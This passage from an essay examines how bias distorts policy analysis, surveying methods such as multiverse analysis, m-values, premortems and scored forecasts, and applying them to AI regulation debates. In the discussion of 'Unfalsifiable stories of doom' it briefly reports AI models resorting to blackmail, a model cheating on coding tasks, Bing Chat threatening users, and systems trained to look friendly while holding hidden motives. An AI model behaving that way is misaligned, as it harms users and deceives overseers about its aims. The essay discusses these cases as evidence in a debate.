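**Asking a second analyst** is an older method. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society gave four scholars the same unseen Assyrian inscription, and their translations agreed almost perfectly, which persuaded people that the language had been deciphered. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes this case and another in which the analysts disagreed. Two articles in the journal *Surgery* used the same data to ask whether a retrieval bag reduces infections after appendix removal. One found that it did and the other that it did not, though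 both analyses were reasonable.

According to guidance on multi-analyst studies, one extra analyst, or a handful, is often enough to find out whether a conclusion is robust, but estimating how much results vary takes many more. The organisers should not tell the extra analysts which result they expect or which methods they prefer, and the analysts should not discuss their work until all of them have submitted it. The obvious way to cheat is to pick analysts known to use the method one likes. In a survey, 48 methodologists gave each of the ten recommendations a median rating of at least eight out of nine. This shows agreement among specialists, most of whom had helped to revise the draft, but doesn't measure how much the practices improve results.

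**Multiverse analysis** needs only one analyst, who lists every defensible option for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Five choices with two options each give 32 specifications, and ten give 1,024. If permits appear to reduce accidents in 30 of the 32, a supporter's choice of specification would hardly affect the conclusion.

People rarely run every valid version of an analysis by hand because it takes so much work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents do it for ten published papers from a leading management journal, for tens of dollars each. One agent listed the choices, a second judged which options were valid before anyone had seen an estimate, a third ran the analyses, and a fourth checked the third's work. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers. Across the 1,755 specifications, some published conclusions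 held up much better than others. For one paper, 95% of the valid specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 3% gave one that was also statistically significant. In five of the ten papers, the text described the finding as robust, but the paper's own data did not support this.

The choice of which models to include can bias a multiverse analysis. Supporters of permits can leave out the model in which permits appear useless, then report that their conclusion held in every test. They can also add dozens of trivial variations on a favourable model, so that most of the results shown are favourable.

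### The m-value, and who decides what is plausible

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of analyses that someone might reasonably have run on the same data. It resembles the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, which measures how often chance alone would produce such an extreme result if the same analysis were run on new data.

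Let Π be a probability distribution over all analyses without major methodological errors. Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from Π and run on the actual data, and let t be the result that somebody reported. Then

m(t; Π) = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t) }

The value of m is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses that give a result at least as low as the reported one and the share that give a result at least as high. If a supporter reports that permits cut accidents by 12%, and 15 out of 1,000 acceptable analyses show a cut of 12% or more, then m is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03. If the supporter had picked an analysis at random from Π, every value of m between 0 and 1 would have been equally likely, so m would have been this low only 3% of the time.

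To estimate Π for the immigration data, Miao and colleagues ran AI agents with positive, negative and neutral views of immigration, and recorded every model the agents tried. Of more than 6,000 models, 4,392 passed a review for major errors. The exercise cost about $100. They then calculated m-values for 897 estimates by 42 of the human teams. Of these estimates, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same distribution. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human estimates and 16.7% among the agents' significant estimates.

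Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also arise without any if people use a wider variety of methods than AI agents, since more of their results would then fall at the extremes of the agents' distribution. About a fifth of the human estimates came from types of model that the agents never used, and in a trial on financial data, Gao and Xiao found that AI agents explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers. The human teams also had little reason to report selectively, because they were sure of a publication. Many of the 897 estimates came from the same teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for a good part of the excess.

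A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method. The analyst may have a good reason, since the best method may be one that few people use. A high m-value does not guarantee that the analysis is correct, because most analysts may be making the same mistake.

Much depends on who decides which analyses belong in Π. Miao and colleagues used an AI reviewer, a different model from the one that had done the analyses. It read a summary of each analysis and decided whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. In a batch of 160 final reports, it passed 86%. To check its judgement, the researchers had people with doctoral-level training in statistics rate 40 of those reports, with three raters per report, without telling them that AI had produced the work. The majority passed 78% of the 40 reports, and the AI reviewer agreed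 with the majority on 70%.

This is weaker support than it sounds. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random, without reading them, would also agree about 70% of the time. Miao and colleagues use a measure that allows for chance differently and describe the agreement as moderate, but by the same measure the human reviewers agreed with each other even less. Competent people evidently do not share a clear idea of which analyses are acceptable. The m-values were fairly stable when a different AI system generated the analyses, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the cases below 0.05. This shows that the two systems have similar habits, but it does not show that either produced the right list of analyses.

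An interested party who controls the list of analyses can get almost any m-value he wants. Suppose the supporter whose result had an m-value of 0.03 adds 100 minor variants of his own analysis, all with similar results. Then 115 of the 1,100 analyses are at least as extreme as the one he reported, and m rises to 0.21. An opponent could discredit a sound result by filling the list with analyses that find no effect.

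Gao and Xiao's rule of judging validity before seeing any estimate helps with this but does not settle who should judge. In three of the ten papers they examined, the AI validator rejected the method behind the main published result, and the papers' authors might reasonably disagree. For a contested policy, the legislator could ask a supporter and an opponent each to list the analyses they consider valid before anyone runs them, and to publish the results for both lists. If a conclusion holds under both, nobody has to choose between them.

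### Optimism about one's own plan

People who design a plan tend to forecast its results by imagining the steps going as intended. In reference-class forecasting, they start instead from the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class. A ministry that expects a railway to cost $100 million might look at Flyvbjerg and colleagues' records, in which railways cost 45% more than estimated on average, and budget for $145 million. It would then adjust that figure only for specific, documented differences between this railway and the others.

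The right correction depends on the stage of the project and the type of cost. In the Swedish projects Eliasson studied, cost estimates rose by almost 60% before final approval, but costs rose by only 4% after it, so a ministry that added 60% to the estimates at final approval would waste a great deal of money. For the cost of complying with regulations, the evidence suggests a small correction, if any, and probably a downward one.

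A correction taken from completed projects is valid only for plans that have passed the same kind of selection. In the earlier example of ten railways, the five that the ministry built had looked cheap at $80 million each and cost 25% more. Adding 25% to every future estimate would give the right figure for projects like those. But it would raise the estimates for the five rejected railways from $120 million to $150 million each, when they would have cost $100 million.

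These records show the size of the errors that the method is meant to correct, but not whether forecasters who use it do better. Promoters can also adapt to the method. If they know the ministry will add 45%, they can submit an estimate of $69 million and end up at $100 million again.

For a new kind of policy, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. Suppose licensing reduced accidents in 12 of 20 dangerous industries, but only 3 of 20 attempts to control the spread of a digital technology succeeded (both figures are invented). A supporter of AI permits will find the first class more relevant and start from a 60% chance of success, while an opponent will prefer the second and start from 15%. They should at least choose their classes before looking up the outcomes, and report the results for both classes.

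In a **premortem**, which requires no records, the people responsible for a plan imagine that some years have passed and the plan has failed. Each of them writes down what went wrong without consulting the others, because people may keep quiet about a weakness that their manager has dismissed. They then compare lists and change the plan or the forecast. For the permit rule, one person might write that developers split their training runs in the first year, and another that the office never managed to hire engineers.

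The experiments on considering the opposite give the premortem some indirect support, since both exercises make people look for reasons they would otherwise skip. Opponents of a plan, such as the permit rule, should imagine that it has worked, rather than failed, and explain how.

A team that wants to protect its plan can fill the list of possible failures with harmless ones, such as a late opening or a confusing website. Asking which link in the plan each failure would break, and how likely it is, makes this padding obvious. A list of twenty imaginable failures can also make a plan look hopeless even if their combined probability is small, and vivid stories about success can make a bad plan look good.

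### Agreement within a group

When everyone in an office favours a permit rule, nobody there has much reason to look for its weaknesses. The office can appoint a red team, a group whose job is to attack the rule, or ask one member to act as devil's advocate and argue against it in a meeting. It can also bring in people who really disagree with the rule.

There are reasons to expect real dissenters to be more useful than a devil's advocate. They have often spent years collecting objections, and they keep objecting after the meeting ends. Colleagues can ignore a devil's advocate because they know she doesn't mean it, and still feel they have heard the other side. But people can come to believe a position they were assigned. In Schwardmann and colleagues' study, debaters believed their assigned side a little more after 15 minutes of preparation, so a red team with several months and its own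 budget may develop real doubts. The study measured the debaters' beliefs, however, so it doesn't show whether a group makes better decisions with a devil's advocate or a real dissenter.

An office that doesn't want criticism can choose a junior devil's advocate, give her ten minutes at the end, and record that it considered the objections. A legislator can check for this by asking what the red team found, what changed as a result, and who chose its members.

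Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015), in *Many hands make tight work*, suggest that rival research teams should play devil's advocate for one another, because a team that has worked hard to confirm a finding is unlikely to be good at refuting it. They tried this with 29 teams studying football referees. Each team read and rated descriptions of the others' methods, with names and results removed, and could then revise its own analysis. In the end, twenty teams reported that players with darker skin were significantly more likely to be sent off, and the median estimate was 1.3 times as likely. The teams never agreed on a best method, but most team leaders concluded that the association existed. Silberzahn and Uhlmann report that researchers changed their minds during the process, and that the joint conclusion was more tentative than a single team's would have been.

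Analysts can come to agree after criticism without having learned anything. In Gao and Xiao's trial, 150 AI agents analysed the same financial data. Written reviews by other AI agents left their disagreements almost unchanged. When the agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, most of the disagreement disappeared, largely because they copied those reports. Human analysts may behave differently, but a ministry that circulates an example report before its analysts have finished should not treat their agreement with it as strong evidence that it is correct.

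In an **adversarial collaboration**, two sides that disagree state their predictions, design a test together, and write down in advance how they will interpret every possible result. For the permit rule, someone could hide ten training runs and let a regulator search for them. Suppose the supporter thinks the regulator has an 80% chance of finding each run and the opponent thinks 30%. Finding seven would be about 22 times as likely on the supporter's estimate as on the opponent's. Finding five, which both sides might have claimed as a victory without the calculation, would be about four times as likely on the opponent's estimate as on the supporter's.

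Silberzahn and Uhlmann themselves took part in something close to an adversarial collaboration. In 2013 they published evidence that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as König (king), were more likely to become managers. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn doubted the finding and asked for the data. He got the same result with their method, but a different method, which Silberzahn and Uhlmann came to consider better, showed no connection. They accepted this within weeks of defending the finding in the media, and the three published a joint article that compared the two analyses and gave a shared conclusion.

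In this case one side changed its mind completely and in public. But the three had not agreed on a test beforehand, and one case does not show how often this happens. The two sides also had the same data and a question that better statistics could answer. Borjas and Breznau and their critics also had the same data, but so far neither side has changed its mind.

Even a design that experts approve in advance may not settle a dispute. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) answers critics of a large attempt to repeat a well-known experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Outside experts had examined the design beforehand, but when the attempt failed to find the expected effect, people still disagreed about what the failure meant. Sleegers accepts that it did not refute the theory. An advocate can exploit this kind of uncertainty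 by agreeing to a test so indirect that he can dismiss any result. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) suggests that researchers who reported a finding and those trying to repeat it use blind analysis when they work together, so that neither side can favour an analysis because of its result.

### Undisclosed interests

If an analyst has to disclose who pays him and which policies he has publicly supported, the reader can allow for possible bias. Disclosure should prevent the error in the earlier example, where a legislator mistook a supporter for a neutral analyst and put the permit rule's chance of working at 80% instead of 58%.

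Disclosing an interest could also make matters worse. An analyst who has done so may feel free to argue harder because readers know where he stands, and they may not discount his work enough. Suppose he endorses 90% of the plans that would fail, up from 70% before he disclosed. His favourable report now justifies only a 51% probability that a plan will work. If a legislator who reads it lowers her estimate from 80% to 75%, it is 24 points too high, up from 22 before the disclosure. Lowering it far enough would make her error smaller than before. These invented figures show only that the benefit of disclosure depends on how both people respond to it.

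An advocate can also hide a relevant interest by disclosing it among 30 irrelevant ones. Disclosure reveals payments more easily than strong beliefs or past predictions, which may matter just as much.

Another approach is to hold analysts accountable for how they reach their conclusions rather than for the conclusions themselves. If an analyst's promotion depends on the minister liking her conclusion, she will look for arguments the minister will like. Her employer can instead assess how she searched for evidence, what she did with unwelcome findings and whether she considered alternatives, whatever she concludes. It helps if she knows about the assessment before she starts and does not know the assessor's view of the policy.

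Demanding reasons for a conclusion is different from judging the process that produced it. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite research in which a demand for justification made politicians less able to reach informed decisions. Kunda's account suggests why such a demand might fail. People who want a conclusion already try to build a case that would satisfy a dispassionate observer, and a request for justification at the end only lets them present it. To judge the process, the employer needs a record made during the analysis. An analyst can write a false record afterwards, including doubts she never had, but this is difficult when software keeps a dated log of every model she ran.

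**Scored forecasts** require less trust. The analyst gives a probability for an event that will definitely have happened or not by a certain date, and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. If she really believes that the probability is q but reports p, she expects a penalty of

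q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. For example, suppose an opponent and a supporter of a permit rule both privately give it a 40% chance of passing without a major exemption. The opponent reports 40% and expects a penalty of 0.24, while the supporter reports 80% to encourage his allies and expects a penalty of 0.40.

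The formula rewards honest reporting, but it cannot correct a belief that is already biased. Schwardmann and colleagues offered debaters prizes for accurate answers, and making the prize ten times as large did not clearly reduce their bias. Repeated scores may do more, because they show a forecaster that she keeps being wrong in the same direction. Many of the transport planners never had that experience. Whole policies take years to succeed or fail, but the outcomes of single links are often known sooner, such as whether the legislature passes the rule by the summer or how many hidden runs the regulator finds in its first trial.

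A forecaster can keep a good average score despite biased forecasts by also answering many easy questions. Suppose he scores 0.01 on each of 90 easy questions, where lower is better, and 0.40 on each of ten that he biases to help his cause. His average is 0.049. Honest answers to those ten would have lowered it to about 0.033, and few readers would notice the difference. A legislator should look at his scores on the disputed questions separately and compare them with other people's scores on the same questions. She should also notice when an advocate makes only predictions that nobody can score, such as that permits will "send a signal".

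### The methods compared

The costs in the table are rough and do not include the time of people who have to resolve disputes about the result.

| Method | Distortion addressed | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Uneven scrutiny | Fairly good: several experiments, one on 1,221 public managers and employees, but little on committed advocates | Minutes |
| Blind analysis | Uneven scrutiny and selective search | Strong in principle if the disguise holds; its proponents call for more tests | A second person and some delay |
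| Reversal test | Preference for the status quo | Good evidence for the bias; the case for the test itself is an argument | Minutes |
| Stating the test in advance | Selective search | Moderate: prevents discarding results, but plans did not stop 73 teams from diverging | Hours or days |
| Second analyst | Selective search | Good at revealing fragile conclusions | One more analysis |
| Multiverse analysis | Selective search | Good at revealing fragile conclusions, if people accept the list of valid choices | Tens of dollars in computing per paper, plus expert time |
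| m-value | Selective search | Early: one main application, with an innocent explanation still open | About $100 in computing, plus expert time |
| Reference-class forecasting | Optimism about one's own plan | Indirect: records show the errors it should correct | Days or weeks to collect cases |
| Premortem | Optimism about one's own plan | Indirect, from considering the opposite | An hour or two |
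| Red team or devil's advocate | Agreement within a group | Indirect; depends on whether the critics have time and independence | A meeting, or months for a full team |
| Adversarial collaboration | Agreement within a group and uneven scrutiny | Limited: one side changed its mind in a similar case, and disputes can outlast an agreed design | Months |
| Disclosure | Undisclosed interest | Uncertain: helps only if readers discount enough | Very little |
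| Accountability for the process | Undisclosed interest and uneven scrutiny | Indirect; a bare demand for justification has done harm | Continuous record-keeping |
| Scored forecasts | Undisclosed interest and optimism | Sound mathematics for honest reporting; prizes alone did not clearly reduce bias | Little work, but sometimes years of waiting |

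## Advocacy and analysis in AI policy

Analysts of AI policy seldom find out whether they were right, so they can hold a mistaken view for a whole career. Railway forecasters can eventually compare their forecasts with passenger counts, but many of the harms that people fear from AI have never happened, and the worst could happen only once.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. That record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch. But if every launch had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed 63% of the time. People could cite the record as evidence that the shuttle was safe or argue that a disaster was still to come, depending on what they hoped or feared.

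### Evidence that developers hold

Developers hold much of the evidence about AI and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had caused them. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to document their products' dangers, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court.

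This advice makes it harder for a reader to treat a firm's silence as a sign of bad results, because the firm may be hiding a poor result or may never have looked for the danger.

Some effects of AI are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, and anyone can check whether it still does. Subtler associations often remain and are harder to find. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mainly measured how capable the systems were. An analyst who relies on the available tests will miss some risks even with no preference about the answer.

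Many of the people who produce the evidence work for companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite research by Abdalla and Abdalla in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

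### What each party stands to gain

Developers lose time and money under most rules, but a rule can also hold back their competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to practices such as risk assessments, so a law requiring them might add little to these companies' costs and more to a new rival's. Smaller firms have their own interests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, conclude that a prominent argument for AI causing human extinction is a poor basis for public policy. They founded Mechanize, a company whose stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work.

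Investors gain when the companies they own can grow quickly. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

Safety organisations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has moved from technical research towards public warnings. Yudkowsky wrote in February 2026 that he had stopped expecting the technical work to be finished in time. If MIRI announced that the danger was small, some of its donors would probably stop giving.

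Critics of claims about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, have public positions to protect. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book with the opposite message, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Regardless of their income, either pair would find it embarrassing to reverse its position.

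Governments want the jobs and taxes that AI companies bring, but voters will blame governments for a disaster. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California, where many AI developers are based, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI. He said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. Regulators, by contrast, have an incentive to favor new rules, which bring them staff and powers.

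A party with any of these interests may still be sincere. A developer may oppose a rule because its engineers know that the rule would not work, and a safety organisation may have attracted its donors because its claims were correct.

### Demands for evidence

Newsom was one of many people who have called for "evidence-based AI policy". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, and warn against treating everyone who makes this demand as one group. But they argue that too high a standard can serve delay, whether or not the speaker intends it. Their argument has four steps:

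1. The existing evidence leaves out risks that are new, hard to measure or inconvenient for developers.
2. If governments wait for this evidence to become convincing, they will neglect those risks.
3. Some rules produce evidence, for example by making developers report accidents.
4. Ignorance is therefore a reason to adopt these rules now.

They cite past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies paid for doubtful research and said that it was too early to act. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". An admission from inside a campaign, like the supporter's unfavourable report in the earlier table, is stronger evidence than an accusation from opponents.

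Still, the danger was real in all four disputes. To learn how often a demand for evidence signals bad faith, a researcher would also need cases where people asked for more evidence and the feared harm never appeared. Casper and colleagues also print three unsigned quotations that ask for more evidence, and invite the reader to guess which are about AI. One is from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and one from a 1990 paper against climate action. The quotations are strikingly similar, but an honest person with weak evidence would use much the same words.

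The fourth step depends on the kind of rule. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They grant that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, and instead propose 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

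In MacCoun's formula, the standard of proof for a rule depends on how bad it would be to impose the rule needlessly, compared with missing a real danger. If needless registration is a tenth as bad as missing the danger, a government should require registration once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a needless ban is as bad as missing the danger, the threshold for a ban is 50%. Two people who agree that the chance is 20% should then support registration and oppose the ban, provided each rule would work. Part of the dispute over "enough" evidence is therefore about how bad each mistake would be.

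The opposing argument is that rules based on weak evidence can do harm. They may burden the wrong companies or stop useful research, and governments often keep a rule after the reason for it has gone. Casper and colleagues accept that the cost of training a model and the computation it uses can be poor guides to its danger. But they call the downside of registration "practically negligible" compared with the long list of risks that AI poses to society. They should have compared it with how much registration would reduce those risks. As an invented example, the risks might amount to an expected loss of $100 billion a year, and registration might require $20 million of paperwork. Registration would then be worth having if it cut the risks by 1%, saving $1 billion, but not if it cut them by 0.01%, saving $10 million.

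Both sides could be more specific about what would change their minds. Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on how much risk AI adds. Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when these had been met, and that a detailed catalogue of AI risks existed before the article appeared. The objection is fair, but Casper and colleagues name no finding that would lead them to repeal any of their 15 rules, so they are open to a similar one.

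They also report that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which. The authors should have disclosed these ties, because a policymaker who knew of them might reasonably have read the article differently. The ties do not affect how clear the milestones are.

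### Whether researchers should become advocates

People who agree that AI is dangerous also disagree about what is lacking. Some say it is political will, because it is already clear why developers release systems too early, and cheap precautions such as outside audits have been available for years. They argue that companies neglect these precautions because nobody requires them, and that another report will not change that. They want researchers to move into advocacy now, since industry will fight a serious bill no matter when it is introduced, and advocates learn mainly by practice.

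Others reply that it is still unclear which policies would work. A contributor to the online discussion *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that a pause on AI could do net harm even if legislators adopted it after well-reasoned lobbying. The systems it stopped might never have become dangerous, and might have helped medical researchers. Some theories about how to make AI go well also contradict each other, so advocates need some confidence that their own plans do not make things worse.

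Both arguments can be right, about different policies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rule does 10 units of good if it works and 10 units of harm if it backfires, and a campaign would raise its chance of adoption by ten percentage points. The campaigners could instead first commission a study that would show whether the rule would work or backfire, and campaign only if it would work.

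| Chance that the rule does good | Value of campaigning now | Value of studying first, if there is still time to campaign | Chance of still being in time that makes the study worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 57% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 95% |

In the first row, the study is worth the wait if the chance to campaign has somewhat better than even odds of surviving the delay. In the second row, almost any delay is a mistake. The argument for advocacy is therefore strongest for rules that are unlikely to backfire, which is probably truer of a duty to report accidents than of a ban on training large models. The argument for research is strongest where harm is a serious possibility and a study could detect it soon. Real studies are less reliable than the one assumed here, so they are worth less. People who respond that more research is needed have a weak argument unless they can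 name the study and explain how its result would change the plan.

Advocacy groups and research institutes each have a reason to choose numbers that favour their own side, because each grows when funding moves toward it. Nobody knows what the right ratio of researchers to advocates would be, so the fact that researchers outnumber advocates in this field does not establish an imbalance, though people sometimes cite it as a sign of one.

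The call for researchers to become advocates has another drawback. If 15 minutes of preparation shifted the debaters' beliefs, researchers who spend several years campaigning for a rule may become worse judges of whether it would work. Outsiders would also find it harder to rely on them. A field could limit both problems by having different people do the advocacy and the analysis, and by saying openly who does which.

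### The exchange over "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and that such systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to natural selection, from which nobody could easily have predicted that people would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that training is more like human learning and that its results should be more predictable, because training adjusts every part of the network that produces the behaviour, while natural selection can act on behaviour only through the genes.

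Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cannot be tested. If it makes predictions only about future superhuman systems, no result from today's systems could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in an online appendix, such as models that resorted to blackmail and a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too, so the list fits a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives. But people have done almost every bad thing a computer program could do, and a theory of human-like motives that covers all of it would also be hard to refute.

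Barnett and colleagues regard the good behaviour of AI systems in everyday use as evidence against hidden alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as very weak evidence, because companies train their systems to appear friendly. The two sides disagree about a likelihood ratio, which evidence could help to estimate. If a well-meaning system would behave well 99% of the time and one with hidden motives 95% of the time, good behaviour favours the view that the system is well-meaning by a factor of only 1.04. If the system with hidden motives would behave well only half the time, the factor is almost 2. Each side could commit to a figure for a type of test on which the developer has not trained the system to look good.

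When a reader reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, much of the discussion was about money. Nick Laing called the essay's arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the writers' business, Mechanize, depends on speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which by Bouchard's figures paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both might lose their jobs if they said the risk was low. Thomas Kwa, who had worked at MIRI, thought these salaries were unremarkable for the AI industry, and said that Barnett, one of the essay's writers, would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

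Barnett himself thought it unlikely that money had influenced Yudkowsky, who could earn as much elsewhere. He granted the suspicion was more plausible in his own case, but pointed out that he had publicly criticised arguments about AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky said a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so he would feel free to change his mind. He added that he had already sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice.

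Barnett's earlier writing makes it unlikely that the company created his opinion, and Yudkowsky's past changes of direction suggest that he could survive another, but neither rules out motivated reasoning. Another commenter observed that Barnett's record shows he isn't lying, but that people can deceive themselves even when it does them considerable harm. The company may also have made him less willing to change a view he already held. Barnett thought that friends and colleagues influence people's opinions more than money does. If he is right, comparing salaries misses the larger source of bias on both sides.

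Advocacy motives have no bearing on whether training resembles natural selection, or on how a system with hidden motives would behave. They matter more where readers have to trust someone's selection of evidence, such as which incidents Yudkowsky and Soares listed, or Barnett and colleagues' claim that bad behaviour is rare, for which they give no count. Bouchard remarked that only one comment so far had addressed the essay's substance.

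One commenter, David T, pointed out that both sides earn their living from the belief that AI is extremely important, and that they differ less from each other than from people who hold equally strong views about malaria. Competition between advocates brings out a fact only if one of them wants it known. If AI turned out to be a fairly ordinary technology, neither a company that promises to automate all work nor an institute that warns of extinction would have much reason to look for evidence of that.

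### Hopes about what powerful people think

An AI law can work only if a legislature enacts it, so analysts try to find out what ministers, party leaders and heads of companies really believe. Much of this information comes from private conversations. A colleague who hears "the ministry is more sympathetic than it looks" from someone with good contacts will be inclined to believe it but cannot check it.

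A campaigner's contacts in government are not a random sample of officials. Suppose 30% of officials in a ministry favour strict AI rules, and a campaigner is four times as likely to know a supporter of the rules as a non-supporter. About 63% of her contacts will then favour the rules. Officials also like to stay on good terms with people who may be useful to them. If a quarter of her sceptical contacts politely seem to agree with her, she will count about 72% of her contacts as allies, even if she reports every conversation accurately.

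Her own interests bias her the same way. Donors and recruits prefer a campaign that can win, and she will look foolish if she has predicted that the ministry will come round and it doesn't. A campaigner against the rules can make the same mistakes about the ministry, since he will know the other officials.

People sometimes have a reason to exaggerate disagreement. Someone who wants to influence the opposition party may gain by describing the government as hostile, and someone who predicted hostility will want to have been right. These pressures are probably weaker than the pressure to exaggerate agreement, because few people gain by offending an institution that has power over them. So when a campaigner has been trying to win over a ministry, her report that it is hostile deserves more weight than her report that it is friendly.

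If two or three people make the decision, average opinion may not matter much. An analyst can ask which official said what, whether that official has any say over the bill, and whether he would repeat it in public. She can also turn the impression into a dated forecast, such as a 60% chance that the minister publishes a draft bill by June, and compare her forecasting record with that of someone who has no contacts.

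### Attempts at structured disagreement

Opponents in the debate on AI have sometimes tried to organise their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in 2024. "AI 2027" describes a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, while the essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that its effects will arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. Writers from the two works issued a joint statement in 2025.

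Readers can learn different things from the two formats. A collaboration on forecasts is useful when it finds an event that will be settled fairly soon and to which the two sides assign different probabilities. If a worried group gives some event in the next two years a 60% chance and a sceptical group gives it 10%, its occurrence would favour the worried group by a factor of 6, and its absence would favour the sceptics by a factor of 2.25. An event to which both give 50% would favour neither, however dramatic it was. Forecasts of human extinction are the least useful for this purpose, because nobody would be alive to score them if extinction happened.

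If the groups have not listed such events in advance, a serious accident with an AI system might persuade one side that worse is coming and the other that ordinary safety measures can deal with it.

A joint statement records points that the signatories could agree on. When people with opposite interests both accept a claim, their agreement is better evidence for it than either side's assertion alone, as the earlier example of two biased reports showed. Their agreement is weaker evidence when they share an interest, such as the importance of AI itself. The signatories also choose which points to include, so a long list of agreements does not show that their disagreements are few or small. For example, they may agree that developers should be more open while their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 100.

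### Measuring the bias in AI policy analysts

None of the experiments on lawyers, debaters, forensic experts and social scientists included people who analyse AI policy for a living. The results make it likely that these analysts are biased too, but do not show by how much. The debaters were much less biased than the participants in earlier laboratory studies, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI policy analysts to resemble one group more than the other.

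A direct test could borrow Mahoney's design. Researchers would send analysts at AI companies, safety organisations and universities a report on a method for detecting dangerous abilities in AI models. Every copy would describe the same method, but a randomly chosen half would report that it worked and the other half that it failed. If analysts at safety organisations rated the method more highly when the result favoured regulation, and analysts at companies did the reverse, their preferences or expectations would be affecting their judgement of its quality. To study the effect of advocacy itself, researchers could pay analysts to write a brief for or against a rule, assign the sides at random, and ask them before and after writing to estimate the probability that each step in the rule's mechanism would work.

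Recruiting participants would be difficult. The field is small, many of its members know one another, and some would recognise the study's purpose. As in the immigration study, very few participants might come from one side.

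## A worked check of a plan to limit AI training

The supporter and the opponent of the permit rule must agree on what the rule is before they can estimate its links. Suppose they choose a United States federal law, enacted by the end of 2030, that requires a permit to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They agree that the rule works if it cuts the risk from dangerous systems by 40%. Each also considers the opposite by looking for the best evidence against their own view of every link.

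### The evidence on each link

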